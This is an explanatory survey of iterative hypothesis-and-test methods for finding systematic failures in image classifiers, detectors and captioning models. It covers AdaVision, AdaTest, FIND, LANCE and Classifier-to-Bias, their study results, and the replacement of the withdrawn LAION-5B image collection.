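# Iterative hypothesis-and-test loops for finding failures in vision models

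## What a hypothesis-and-test loop does

A hypothesis-and-test loop is a procedure for finding where a computer vision model, called the target model, fails. A person or program proposes a kind of image on which the target model may fail, obtains images of that kind, runs the model on them, and uses the results to choose the next proposal.

In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) asked people to look for errors in ViT-H/14, a large image classifier (a model that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list). The researchers picked bananas as a category because errors seemed hard to find there, as the classifier labels about 90% of bananas correctly on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. But when a banana lay on a kitchen countertop, the classifier often output "microwave", even though there was no microwave in the picture.

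A loop can reach a finding like this in four steps.

1. Propose. The tester writes down a hypothesis, a statement in words of the images on which the target model will fail, or of the visual attribute it relies on. A first attempt might be "the classifier fails on bananas in unusual places".
2. Obtain images. The tester collects bananas in baskets, bananas on countertops, bananas beside banana bread.
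3. Observe. The target model labels each picture, and the tester marks each answer as right or wrong. Suppose the errors pile up on the countertops, and the wrong label is usually "microwave".
4. Refine. The wrong label is a clue, and the tester now suspects that the classifier has learned to connect countertops with microwaves. The new hypothesis makes predictions that the old one did not: other objects on countertops should fail too, and bananas on a garden table should not. Those pictures are the next ones to obtain.

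If bananas on garden tables fail just as often, the countertop is not the cause and the tester has to think again.

### Tests, topics and systematic failures

Gao and colleagues define a test as an image together with the behaviour expected of the target model on it. Their testers accepted any label that named an object in the picture, so they passed a photograph of wine bottles that the classifier labelled "china cabinet", because there was a china cabinet in the background. Under a stricter definition of expected behaviour, the same output would be a failure.

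A topic is a group of images that share a concept a person can understand, such as "banana on kitchen countertop". Its failure rate is the share of its tests that the target model fails. A systematic failure, which Gao and colleagues call a bug, is a topic *t* for which

P(test fails | image drawn from *t*) ≫ P(test fails | image drawn from all images).

The sign ≫ means "much greater than", but the definition sets no threshold. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) accept a claimed weakness when the model's accuracy on the group is at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the whole class.

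The baseline on the right-hand side of the inequality can also be chosen in different ways. Across six household categories, ViT-H/14 failed on 1.33% of the images that Gao and colleagues found with a generic description such as "a photo of a banana". It failed on 11.47% of ImageNet's own pictures of the same categories, under a marking rule that counts more answers as wrong. A topic with a 10% failure rate is therefore seven times worse than the first baseline but no worse than the second. The source of the images also affects the failure rate, which for one set of 30 topics was 27.4% on pictures from a large web collection and 23.3% on pictures from Google's image search. Anyone who reports a failure rate should state the image source and the baseline.

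### The tools

A classifier scores how strongly a picture fits each label on its list and outputs the label with the highest score. These scores give a tester more information than whether the output was right or wrong. If "banana" only just outscores "microwave" on a photograph of a banana, the classifier is correct, but the narrow margin helps the tester decide where to look for failures next.

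An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an image or a text. Embeddings of similar content lie close together. The model CLIP embeds both pictures and phrases in one shared space, so the phrase "banana on kitchen countertop" lands near photographs of that scene. Gao and colleagues obtain their images by embedding the phrase and fetching its nearest neighbours from LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned pictures from the web.

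If no suitable photograph exists, a text-to-image generator can create an image from a written description. An image editor can alter an existing picture according to a written instruction, such as "replace the countertop with grass". Editing allows a sharper comparison because the banana stays the same while its surroundings change, provided that the editor makes the requested change and no others.

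A vision-language model takes images and text together as input and outputs text, so it can describe a batch of images or check whether a countertop appears in them. An agent is a program in which such a model, or a text-only one, chooses the actions. The model writes a command, and the program runs it and returns the output to the model, which then writes the next command. This model is called the agent's backbone. In MIT CSAIL's *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), or MAIA, the backbone writes short Python programs that call an image generator and an image editor as tools.

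### What a loop adds

Researchers usually evaluate a model by measuring its accuracy on a fixed set of examples that it did not see in training. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) give two reasons why this can overestimate the model's performance. The held-out examples often contain the same biases as the training data, and a single average hides where the errors are. One model they tested, which judged whether two questions mean the same thing, was 91.1% accurate on the standard dataset. But it failed on 98% of the pairs they gave it that differ only in "before" and "after", such as whether it is unhealthy to eat before 10pm and whether it is unhealthy to eat after 10pm.

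A fixed test set also limits how much evidence a tester can gather about a suspected failure. If a model is 90% accurate, a hundred photographs of bananas yield ten errors, and perhaps two of those show a countertop. Two errors are enough to suspect that countertops are a problem, but too few to confirm it. A loop can test the suspicion with fifty more photographs of bananas on countertops from outside the dataset.

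Slice discovery algorithms group a model's existing errors by visual similarity, and a person or a captioning model then describes each group in words. This is a single pass that doesn't test the description. Johnson and colleagues measured how often such descriptions are correct. They showed 15 computer science students groups of images from two slice discovery algorithms, along with random samples of errors for comparison, and asked for a hypothesis about each group. The researchers then gathered new images matching each hypothesis and ran the model on them. They found enough images to test 136 hypotheses, of which 70 (51%) were correct. The rate was 73% for groups from Domino, the better algorithm, and 35% for the random samples.

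In this study, how well a description fit its group did not indicate whether it was correct. Hypotheses that matched at least 15 of the 20 displayed images were correct 60% of the time, against 61% for all hypotheses from the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because the algorithms look for groups with many errors, and so tend to pick the failures out of a larger population that the model mostly handles well. Gao and colleagues found an example with ViT-H/14. The caption for one group of images read "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom", but the classifier failed on only 10% of new pictures of women on chairs with brooms, so the caption did not capture whatever had caused the original errors.

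Because a loop retrieves new images, it can show that its own description is wrong, but whether it does depends on which images it retrieves. Johnson and colleagues point out that most tools for checking a hypothesis retrieve the examples most similar to those that already support it. They suggest looking for counter-examples instead, to guard against confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or interpret evidence in ways that support an existing hypothesis.

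### From testing language models to testing vision models

Software engineers have long used behavioural testing, which compares a program's outputs with the expected ones without examining its code. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to language models with a tool called CheckList. Users write sentence templates, and the software expands each template into many tests and reports a failure rate. The method finds real faults, but someone has to imagine each fault beforehand.

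In *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) used a language model to come up with new tests. Their tool, AdaTest, puts a few existing tests on a topic (seven by default) into a prompt for GPT-3, which writes between 25 and 150 similar ones. AdaTest runs the target model on all of them and sorts them by how badly the model did. A person looks at the top few, discards the invalid ones, and files the rest under topics and subtopics. The tests that the person keeps go into the next prompt, and the process repeats.

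In one session, the target was Microsoft's commercial sentiment classifier, and the starting tests had found no failures of the kind being tested for. After one round of suggestions, the tool found "I am a racial minority", which the classifier rated as negative. The person rejected another apparent failure, "I'm tired of being silenced", because that sentence really is negative. GPT-3 suggested the tests, and the person decided what counted as an error. The classifier's scores guided the search even while every test passed. One user worked through a series of negative reviews for which the classifier's confidence in "positive" rose from 0 for "This is not good" to 0.28, then 0.6, and finally 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good".

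Ten experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. They found many in topics where the earlier CheckList tests had recorded failure rates of 4% and 0% on the same classifier, so a test set can cover the right topic and still miss failures that a search finds. Among 24 people with no technical background, the gain was about tenfold over a tool in which they typed their own tests. Some of that gain may come from practice, because everyone used the plain tool first. Ribeiro and Lundberg put a loose upper limit of 2.5 times on the effect of learning, which would still leave a fourfold gain. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) describes a later version of AdaTest that added a visible tree of topics and a "Not sure" button for tests whose right answer is debatable.

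*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) then removed the person from the loop by introducing the Automated Interpretability Agent, which works only with text and numbers. The agent chooses inputs to an unknown function, reads the outputs, and describes the function in words. To grade these descriptions, the researchers also built a benchmark of the same name, with more than 2,000 functions whose correct descriptions are known. Some functions are numerical and some rearrange strings of letters. Others imitate parts of a neural network by scoring words against a hidden concept or by mapping, for example, countries to capitals.

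A loop can collect evidence that refutes a conclusion and still report that conclusion. In one run with GPT-4 as the backbone, the agent began with six everyday words, and only "car" scored high, at 0.98. The next round included "bicycle" (0.41) and "airplane" (close to 0). Guessing that the concept was transport, the agent then tested "bus" (0.98), "boat" (close to 0) and "train" (0.13). After a last round with motorcycles and submarines, it reported that the function selects ground transportation vehicles. The hidden concept was road transport. The low score for "train" in the third round was evidence against the broader category, but the final description did not account for it. In another run, the agent measured a function that drops steeply between 5 and 8, then reported that the drop was between −6 and 0.

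The best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Schwettmann and colleagues attribute part of this to a narrow search. Language models tend to start with words like "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to arachnids. When GPT-4 was given ten example inputs to start from, two of them relevant, its success on the hidden-concept functions rose from 56% to 89%, but it also reached 89% when it saw the examples and ran no experiments. Experiments helped on the factual mappings, where success rose from 74% with the examples alone to 92% with examples followed by experiments. Some of these mappings contain a planted exception, such as a country-to-capital function that returns nothing for South America.

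The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) still uses a similar loop to study components of language models. In each round, the agent, running on Claude Opus 4.1, analyses the last results, states three to five hypotheses and proposes the next experiments.

Loops for vision models come in three kinds, according to who chooses the next experiment. In a human-guided loop, such as Gao and colleagues' AdaVision, a person judges the tests and decides what to explore next. In a scripted loop, the designer fixes the steps in advance and a program runs them without human input. In an agent-driven loop, such as MAIA, a language model chooses each experiment as it goes. SAIA, the agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), does this too, but it also tests its conclusion on new images and starts again if the conclusion fails.

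## Running the loop with a person: AdaVision

Gao and colleagues built AdaVision, a human-guided loop in which programs fetch the pictures, run the target model on them and suggest where to look next. A person judges the model's outputs and chooses among the suggestions. An inner loop searches for failures within one topic, and an outer loop proposes new topics.

The user works in a web browser, where each topic is a folder and each test is a row with a picture beside the target model's output. The public code, *AdaVision*, accepts classifiers, object detectors (which draw a box around each object and name it) and captioning models (which describe a picture in a sentence). To connect a model, the user writes a short wrapper that takes a list of image addresses and returns the model's outputs with its confidence in each.

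### Searching within a topic

The inner loop runs as follows.

1. The user types a topic, such as "stop sign". The program embeds the text with CLIP and fetches the nearest pictures from LAION-5B.
2. The target model processes these pictures, and the outputs appear on the screen.
3. The user marks a small number of tests as pass, fail or off-topic. A test is off-topic if the search made a mistake and the picture contains no stop sign, or if the target model would never meet such a picture in real use. Users mark failures first, because failures steer the next search.
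4. The program picks up to three of the on-topic pictures, preferring failures, and blends their embeddings with the embedding of the topic text. The blend is the next query.
5. The program fetches the pictures nearest to the new query and discards any that closely resemble a test the user has already seen (a cosine similarity above 0.9 between the two embeddings). It then runs the target model on the rest.
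6. Two small classifiers, trained on the user's marks so far, sort the new tests so that likely failures come first. The user returns to step 3.

The user can also rename the topic between rounds, for example from "banana" to "banana on kitchen countertop", which changes the text half of the next query.

Gao and colleagues describe this search as hill-climbing, a procedure that starts at some point, looks at nearby points, moves to a better one and repeats. Here the points are queries in CLIP's embedding space, and a better query brings back more failures. The program doesn't need a description of what the failures have in common. If the model fails on three pictures that all show granite worktops, their embeddings carry that information into the next query even if the user hasn't noticed the granite.

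### Building the next query

The program chooses the three pictures at random, with unequal chances. Each marked test receives the weight

w = 1 − y · s,

where y is 1 for a pass and −1 for a failure, and s is the target model's confidence in its output, between 0 and 1. The weight is close to 2 when the model is confidently wrong and close to 0 when it is confidently right.

Suppose the user has marked four tests. The model failed two, one with confidence 0.9 and one with confidence 0.4, and passed two with the same confidences. The weights are 1.9 and 1.4 for the failures and 0.1 and 0.6 for the passes, which add up to 4. Each draw therefore has a 47.5% chance of picking the high-confidence failure, 35% for the low-confidence failure, 15% for the low-confidence pass and 2.5% for the high-confidence pass. Low-confidence passes keep a reasonable chance because they may lie close to a failure,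 and before the first failure appears they are the program's only guide to where failures might be.

Some commercial services return an answer without a confidence score. The program then sets s to 1 for every test, which gives every pass a weight of 0, so only failures can enter the query. Until the user finds a failure, the formula provides no way to choose among the passes.

The program next averages the three embeddings, using random weights that add up to 1. Call the result q_i (i for image) and the embedding of the topic text q_t. To combine them, the program uses spherical interpolation, which picks a point on the arc between two directions:

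q = [sin((1 − λ)θ) / sin θ] · q_i + [sin(λθ) / sin θ] · q_t

Here θ is the angle between q_i and q_t. When both have length one, cos θ is their dot product. The number λ sets the position on the arc, from the pictures alone at λ = 0 to the text alone at λ = 1. The program draws a new λ uniformly at random between 0 and 1 each time.

If q_i and q_t are 60 degrees apart and λ = 1/2, both coefficients are sin 30° / sin 60° = 0.5 / 0.866 = 0.577, so the query is 0.577 q_i + 0.577 q_t. It lies 30 degrees from each vector and has length one, since 0.577² × (1 + 1 + 2 cos 60°) = 1. A plain average of the two would have length 0.866. With λ = 1/4, the coefficients are 0.816 for q_i (the pictures) and 0.299 for q_t (the text), and the query lies 15 degrees from q_i and 45 degrees from q_t.

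Queries near the image end of the arc retrieve images that look like the earlier failures but may no longer contain a stop sign, while queries near the text end stay on topic but make little use of what the user has found. Drawing λ at random spreads the searches over the whole range, and the user screens out stray images by marking them off-topic.

### Sorting the results

The two small classifiers are support vector classifiers, which are simple models that draw a boundary between two groups of points. One separates passes from failures, and the other separates on-topic tests from off-topic ones. Each takes the CLIP embedding of the picture joined end to end with the CLIP embedding of the target model's output as text. Because the input includes the target model's output, the first classifier can learn that the label "microwave" is usually wrong for a picture of a countertop.

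The program puts the tests that the first classifier most confidently predicts to be failures at the top of the list, and the most confidently predicted passes below them. It puts tests that the second classifier predicts to be off-topic at the end. Training and running the two classifiers takes less than a second, so the program retrains them after every round.

The screen also shows a predicted pass or fail for each test, and users can skip the predicted passes once the predictions seem accurate enough. This saves much of the work, but users who skip them may miss new kinds of failure, because the classifier may wrongly predict a pass when a failure looks unlike the ones it learned from.

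### Proposing new topics

Gao and colleagues found that people label pictures easily but struggle to think of new topics, even for a single object. The outer loop therefore uses GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) to suggest topics. The program first inserts an object or an existing topic into prompt templates, producing prompts such as "List some unexpected places to see a banana". Other templates cover things usually found with the object, things of the same shape, artistic representations of it, and conditions that would make it hard to see.

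Several of these templates correspond to ways a classifier can go wrong. For example, a list of things usually found with a banana may expose a learned association, and a list of things with the same shape may expose confusion between lookalikes.

In a second step, the program puts GPT-3's answers into a new prompt, along with topics the user has already explored that had high failure rates. The topics with the highest rates go last because GPT-3 gives extra weight to the end of a prompt. GPT-3 continues the list with similar topic names, and the user picks the ones that seem interesting and important. GPT-3 wrote the tests themselves in AdaTest, but in AdaVision it writes only topic names, and the pictures come from the search.

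Even many poor suggestions do little harm, because the user can reject each one at a glance. In the user study below, 24 of the 34 participants who used the suggestions found them helpful.

### Whether adapting to failures helps

Gao and colleagues first tested the adaptive search on its own. They chose 12 broad topics, six for a classifier and six for an object detector. The classifier topics had the form "a photo of a banana", and the six objects were a banana, broom, candle, lemon, sandal and wine bottle. The detector topics were a cyclist, motorcycle, car, stop sign, person and animal, each "on the road". For each topic, they collected 100 pictures with the adaptive search and 100 with a search that used only the topic name, then counted the failures in each set.

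The adaptive search found significantly more failures. It needed a few to start from, then quickly found others like them. One of the researchers labelled all the pictures, so the result depends on one person's judgement of what counts as a failure. The topics were deliberately easy. The models rarely fail on them, so a search by name alone finds mostly pictures that the models get right.

The user study tested whether the full tool helps people. The 40 participants came from universities and industry, and all had taken at least one graduate-level course in machine learning, computer vision or language processing. In a one-hour video call, each participant practised for ten minutes on a separate category and then tested one model in two timed rounds. They used the full tool in one round. In the other, the researchers switched off the topic suggestions, the predicted marks and the adaptive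 search, so participants could only run a CLIP search by topic name and see the target model's outputs beside the pictures.

| Task | Target model | Categories | What counted as a failure | Participants | Minutes per round | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | ViT-H/14 | banana, broom | The label names an object that is not in the picture | 16 | 20 | 0.588 |
| Object detection | Google Cloud Vision | bicycle, stop sign | The model finds none of the bicycles or stop signs present | 16 | 15 | 0.882 |
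| Captioning | OFA-Huge | kitchen, elementary school | An error about an object or action that would badly mislead a visually impaired person | 8 | 20 | 0.967 |

With the full tool, participants found nearly twice as many failures. The effect size in the table is the average difference between the two rounds divided by the standard deviation of that difference. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. All three differences were statistically significant, although the captioning result comes from only eight people.

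Gao and colleagues instructed participants to move on to a new topic once they had found 10 failures in the current one (8 for object detection), and counted each topic that reached this threshold as a systematic failure. The threshold is a number of failures and not a failure rate, which can't be estimated from a search that seeks out failures. With the full tool, 28 of the 40 participants found at least one systematic failure, compared with 16 without the adaptive features. Twelve participants found two or more with the full tool, compared with one without those features.

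Participants also rated how hard it was to find failures on a scale from 1 to 5, averaging 3.05 with the full tool and 4.10 with the reduced one. Most participants (84.6%) said they could not have found these failures with their existing error-analysis tools.

This study controlled for practice effects better than the AdaTest study with non-experts did, because the order of the rounds was random and each participant tested a different category in the second round. But the reduced tool lacked three features, so the study cannot show how much each contributed. The 12-topic experiment tested the adaptive search separately and found a benefit. The only separate evidence for the topic suggestions is the participants' opinion of them. Participants could also see which version they were using, which may have affected their difficulty ratings more than the number of failures they found.

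Even with the full tool, 12 of the 40 participants did not reach the threshold in any topic. Other participants found systematic failures in the same models, so an unsuccessful session of 15 or 20 minutes is weak evidence that a model is sound.

### What the participants found

Gao and colleagues sort the failures into three groups, and each group calls for a different follow-up.

Some failures came from associations the model had learned. Besides connecting countertops with microwaves, ViT-H/14 connected witch hats with cauldrons, so it could label a picture of a witch on a broom "cauldron" when the picture contained no cauldron. It also often labelled lemons beside a cup of tea as "consomme", a clear soup. A tester who suspects an association can keep the context and change the object, for instance by looking for witches without brooms.

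Others were pictures in which the object was hard to see. For example, Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service, missed stop signs and bicycles partly covered by snow. The natural next test is to vary the amount of snow, because a person couldn't recognize a sign under a thick layer either, so missing it means less than missing one under a light dusting.

OFA-Huge, a captioning model from Alibaba, misidentified oven mitts and misread musical instruments held near the mouth. Gao and colleagues attributed these errors to missing knowledge of the world. The oven mitt error matters a good deal to someone who relies on captions to find their way around a kitchen.

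All three models are now old, so these failures may not hold for current systems. ViT-H/14 dates from 2020 and OFA from 2022, and the participants tested Google's service as it stood in 2022. But the topics are text, so a tester can run them on any other model. Gao and colleagues took 30 topics from sessions on ViT-H/14 and also tested them on ResNet-50, an older and weaker classifier that had played no part in the sessions. ViT-H/14 failed on 28.47% of new pictures from these topics, about three times its rate on groups from Domino. ResNet-50 failed on 56.93%, compared with 15.7% for generic descriptions such as "a photo of a banana". A list of topics can therefore carry over to a weaker model, but the experiment did not test whether it carries over to a stronger one.

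Failures found this way can also help repair the model. After fine-tuning (further training) on 600 pictures from the 30 topics, ViT-H/14's accuracy on new pictures from those topics rose from 72.6% to 91.2%, while its overall ImageNet accuracy stayed at 88.4%.

### Where the method is weak

AdaVision can find failures only on images that its search can retrieve. LAION-5B covers everyday scenes well, but Gao and colleagues warn that it may not suit specialised fields such as medical or satellite imaging. CLIP is also likely to represent such images poorly, so replacing the image collection would solve only part of the problem. A hospital could load its own X-rays into the index, but if CLIP gives X-rays of healthy and diseased lungs similar embeddings, neither the search nor the two small classifiers can tell them apart.

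A second weakness is that CLIP's search gets worse as the topic name becomes more complex, particularly when the name contains several relations whose meaning changes if the objects swap places. For example, CLIP may return much the same pictures for "a dog chasing a child past a parked car" and "a child chasing a dog past a parked car", which use the same words. The user then spends time marking pictures as off-topic, and the search may not return enough suitable pictures to test a hypothesis that depends on who is chasing whom.

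The rest depends on the user, who decides what the right output would have been. That decision affects every later step. Participants in the captioning task were told to ignore errors of number, colour, gender and age. This was sensible for the purpose, but it meant that users would not have flagged a model for always miscounting children. The user also decides which pictures are realistic enough to matter, and marking an unusual scene as off-topic makes the program retrieve fewer scenes like it.

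The search is also vulnerable to confirmation bias. Each round retrieves more pictures that resemble earlier failures, so the user has to think of counter-examples, such as bananas on garden tables, and type them in as a new topic.

Finally, the method relies on judgements a person can make in a second or two, such as whether a picture contains a microwave. *Interactive Visual Assessment for Text-to-Image Generation Models* (2024) argues that this kind of testing does not carry over directly to models that generate pictures, because a generated picture can be wrong in many ways and marking each fault in detail would take too much human effort. Its tool uses a language model to pick out and analyse the failing inputs, while a person guides it.

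### Searching without LAION-5B

LAION-5B, AdaVision's default source of pictures, is no longer available in its original form. LAION (2023), the non-profit that compiled it, explained that the dataset consisted of more than 5.85 billion entries linking to pictures on the public web. LAION never distributed the pictures themselves. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 1,008 of the links led to confirmed or likely child sexual abuse material, and LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December.

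The public search index for LAION-5B went offline with the dataset. AdaVision's code fetches its pictures through Beaumont's *clip-retrieval* (2022), a free package for searching image collections with CLIP. On 5 January 2024, a user of that package opened a public issue titled "laion5B is down" and asked for indexes of other datasets.

LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. It removed 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations and from Thiel, along with tens of millions of entries that its own filters flagged, leaving about 5.5 billion links (LAION, 2024). LAION's project page, *Open by default*, now directs users of the original to this version, as does Hugging Face's *Access to this dataset has been disabled*, which appears in place of a blocked copy of the old data.

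Re-LAION-5B is a poor replacement for most testers. Users must give an affiliation and agree to conditions before downloading it, and LAION strongly advises against using it in industrial settings, where many product testers work. The download contains only links and descriptions. The English part of the stricter version alone takes up 467 GB, according to LAION's page on the hosting site Hugging Face. To search it, a tester would have to download the linked pictures, compute their embeddings and build an index.

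Many of those links no longer work. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) needed only 10,000 pictures from Re-LAION-5B, but had to check every link because a large portion were broken. These losses could distort a test's results if some kinds of picture disappear faster than others. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) looked for such a difference in DataComp CommonPool, another large collection of web links, by comparing 1,000 links that failed with 1,000 that worked. The missing pictures were slightly larger on average and contained slightly more faces.

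Several smaller collections are easier to use. Fondant, a data-processing project, built a CLIP index because LAION's had disappeared. It covers about 9.25 million pictures, the 72% of the smallest DataComp set that Fondant could download. Computing the embeddings took 8 hours and 15 minutes on four graphics cards. The index still points to web addresses, so its pictures can disappear too.

Collections that store the pictures themselves avoid this problem. LanceDB's *laion 1m* has a million LAION pictures with CLIP embeddings and a ready-made index, which is enough to try out the method. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) keeps its own archive of pictures so that the collection stays stable. *MONET* (2026), the largest of these, contains 103.8 million captioned pictures. It also includes the original web addresses, but users don't need them.

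A small team can build an index for a collection of this size. Beaumont reports computing 100 million embeddings in 20 hours on a single consumer graphics card, an Nvidia 3080. At that rate, *MONET* would take about 21 hours once the pictures are on disk, and a company's million photographs from its own cameras would take about 12 minutes. The package also accepts an embedding as a query, which AdaVision needs for its blends of pictures and text.

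Someone who swaps the collection must use the same CLIP model for the query and the index, because every model arranges its embeddings differently. Gao and colleagues used ViT-L/14, whereas Fondant's index and the default settings of *clip-retrieval* use the smaller ViT-B/32. AdaVision's code also takes image URLs as input, so a user with pictures on a local disk has to serve them from a local URL or change the wrapper.

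Unlabelled pictures from a product's own use are the best place to start testing it. They are all realistic because they come from real use, and a customer could meet any failure found among them. A general collection such as *MONET* can then supply scenes that have not yet come up in the product's use.

The smaller collection matters most for narrow topics. Suppose that one web picture in ten million shows a stop sign half covered by snow. A collection of five billion would then contain about 500, and *MONET* about ten. Ten pictures are enough to suggest a failure, but too few for the search to go much further. Gao and colleagues note that an image generator can replace or supplement the collection, and for a topic this rare it may be the only source. The user then has to check that the snow caused the failure, not a flaw in the generated picture.

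## Running the loop as a fixed program

In a scripted loop, a program also judges the target model's answers and chooses what to explore next, two jobs that AdaVision leaves to a person.

A language model can propose the hypotheses. Alternatively, the designer can list a few values for each of several attributes, such as weather and location, and the program combines them. An image generator, image editor or search engine then supplies the pictures.

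Judging whether the vision model failed is harder to automate because no person checks what the pictures show. Most scripted loops take the correct label from the prompt given to the image generator. If the prompt was for a fly, the program marks an unrelated label as a failure. This method fails when the generator draws something else, so many programs use CLIP to discard pictures that don't match their prompts.

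Fixed programs differ most in how they choose the next candidate. Some work through their candidates once, regardless of how the target model does on them. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026), which trains a model to ask another model difficult questions, calls this "open-loop" generation. Other programs use each result in choosing what to test next.

### Captioning the errors and testing the captions

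*Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal, 2022) feeds results back for one round, then does a short clean-up. Its main target was ResNet-50. The following example shows how the program works for pictures of flies.

1. The image generator Imagen makes pictures from the prompt "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)". The share that ResNet-50 gets wrong is the baseline failure rate.
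2. The program sorts the failures by the wrong label and groups the pictures that look alike.
3. The captioning model Flamingo describes the pictures in short sentences, and the program joins the sentences that best fit the whole group. One caption mentioned a blurred background, a fly in focus, a yellow flower and a green background.
4. Imagen makes new pictures from the caption, and the program measures the failure rate on them. A rate well above the baseline supports the caption as a hypothesis.
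5. The program adds each sentence of the caption to the original prompt on its own, keeps the most promising one, and tries removing its adjectives. The caption about flies ended up as "it is on a flower".

Slice discovery stops at step 3. Step 5 also matters because photographs of flowers often have green, blurred backgrounds, so the flowers, the color, or the blur could have caused the errors.

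Wiles and colleagues picked three labels at random and, for each, chose a wrong label to look for. They did not count confusions between close relatives, such as a crayfish labelled as a lobster.

| Object | Sentence the program found | Failure rate without it | Failure rate with it | Wrong label | Rate of that label without it | Rate of that label with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | It is on a flower | 0.48% | 4.11% | Bee | 0.0014% | 0.72% |
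| Crayfish | It is in a net | 0.93% | 6.31% | Chainlink fence | 0.00047% | 1.73% |
| Persian cat | The background is green | 0.11% | 0.64% | Snow leopard | 0.00022% | 0.0032% |

A flower made the label "bee" about 500 times as likely, but the ratio is that large only because the label was so rare without one. ResNet-50 failed on about 4% of the generated flies on flowers, compared with 8% of ImageNet's fly pictures. Wiles and colleagues suggest that the generator may produce unusually typical examples. The table is therefore better evidence that flowers raise the failure rate than of how often the classifier fails on real flies.

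Wiles and colleagues also tried real photographs, taking 30 from Google's image search for each query. The number of pictures labelled "bee" rose from zero for "fly" to two for "fly on flower", and the number labelled "chainlink fence" rose from zero for "crayfish" to four for "crayfish in net". Both changes are in the expected direction, but samples of 30 are too small to rule out chance.

The program missed a stronger failure in Persian cats. The failure rate was 8.15% when the prompt placed the cat in snow, compared with 0.64% for the green background that the program found. Its hypotheses come only from errors in the first batch of pictures, so it is unlikely to find a failure in a scene that the generator seldom draws unprompted. A larger first batch can help only to a limited extent. The program kept generating pictures until it had 20 examples of the wrong label it was looking for,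 which took 9.1 million pictures for ordinary Persian cats labelled as snow leopards.

### Editing one part of a photograph

Two generated pictures of flies differ in many ways besides the flower. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) avoids much of this problem by editing a labelled photograph and comparing the target model's answers before and after the edit. LANCE runs once, in five steps.

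1. The captioning model BLIP-2 describes the photograph, for example as huskies pulling a sled.
2. A language model rewrites the caption, changing one thing. It can change the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the medium (from a photograph to a painting, say). Here it might turn the huskies into schnauzers.
3. A filter discards rewrites that alter the object named in the label, or that barely change the meaning.
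4. The image generator Stable Diffusion edits the photograph to match the new caption. CLIP checks that the picture has changed in the same way as the text.
5. The target model labels both pictures, and the program records the change in accuracy and confidence.

The language model in step 2 is LLaMA-7B, which Prabhu and colleagues fine-tuned on about 600 rewrites by GPT-3.5. They started from photographs in 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers are known to rely heavily on context. The edits lowered accuracy from 79.9% to 74.0% for ResNet-50, from 85.4% to 79.0% for ViT-B, from 85.4% to 81.2% for ConvNext, and from 56.3% to 48.3% for CLIP used as a classifier. Changes to the background affected the models' confidence the most.

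The researchers also passed the photographs through the editor without changing the caption. Accuracy moved by at most 0.4 percentage points, so editing alone does not explain the drops. On all four models, replacing random words in the caption had a smaller effect than the targeted rewrites.

Some edits changed the correct answer, and this control cannot detect them. For a photograph labelled "space bar", for example, the program turned the typewriter into a stapler, which has no space bar. Fifteen people judged 50 of the edited pictures and found the original label still plausible for 95% of them. If that sample is representative, wrong labels alone could lower a good classifier's accuracy by four or five points, as much as ConvNext's whole drop. The individual pairs are more convincing than the drop in accuracy, because a person can see that the schnauzers are still pulling a sled.

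LANCE also groups similar edits to find patterns within a class. For example, ResNet-50 relies on the breed of dog to recognise a dog sled. The program ends after this step, so a tester who wants to know whether the breed matters on other sleds has to make pictures of those sleds separately.

### Starting from a description of the task

LANCE needs labelled photographs to edit, whereas *Classifier-to-Bias* (Guimard, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025) needs only the classifier, its list of labels and a short text description of its task. This program also runs once.

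For each label, the language model Llama 3.1 8B lists attributes that might affect the classifier, with several values for each. For "birdhouse" it might list shape, with the values rectangular, cylindrical and spherical. It then writes a caption for each value, such as "a photo of a spherical birdhouse". The program retrieves 20 pictures per caption, either from Conceptual Captions 12M, a collection of about 12 million web pictures, or from the search engine Bing. It runs the classifier on them and computes a bias score for each value:

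bias score = accuracy for this value − average accuracy for the attribute's other values

Suppose the classifier recognises 19 of 20 rectangular birdhouses, 17 of 20 cylindrical ones and 12 of 20 spherical ones. The accuracies are 0.95, 0.85 and 0.60, so the score for spherical is 0.60 − 0.90 = −0.30. A negative score means the classifier does worse on that value. Guimard and colleagues found that a vision transformer (the same type of classifier as ViT-H/14) does worse on spherical birdhouses than on rectangular ones.

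In the evaluation, any score of at least 0.05 in either direction counted as a bias. With 20 pictures per caption, one picture changes the accuracy by 0.05, so a single wrongly retrieved picture can create or hide a bias.

The evaluation suggests that this noise matters. Guimard and colleagues compared the program's findings with biases computed from ImageNet-X, which labels ImageNet's validation pictures for 16 factors, such as orientation. For ResNet-50, using pictures from Conceptual Captions 12M, the program found 11.2% of these biases with the correct sign and 11.3% with the wrong sign, so it was no better than chance at telling whether a factor it found helped or hurt the classifier. It did better on a face classifier, where, using pictures from Bing, it found 12.3% of biases with the correct sign and 6.9% with the wrong sign.

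These percentages are rough because the researchers matched biases by the similarity of their names and because the program may have found real biases that nobody had labelled. The program still found more of the labelled biases than Bias-to-Text, an earlier method that needs labelled pictures. But its output is more useful as a list of hypotheses to test than as confirmed failures.

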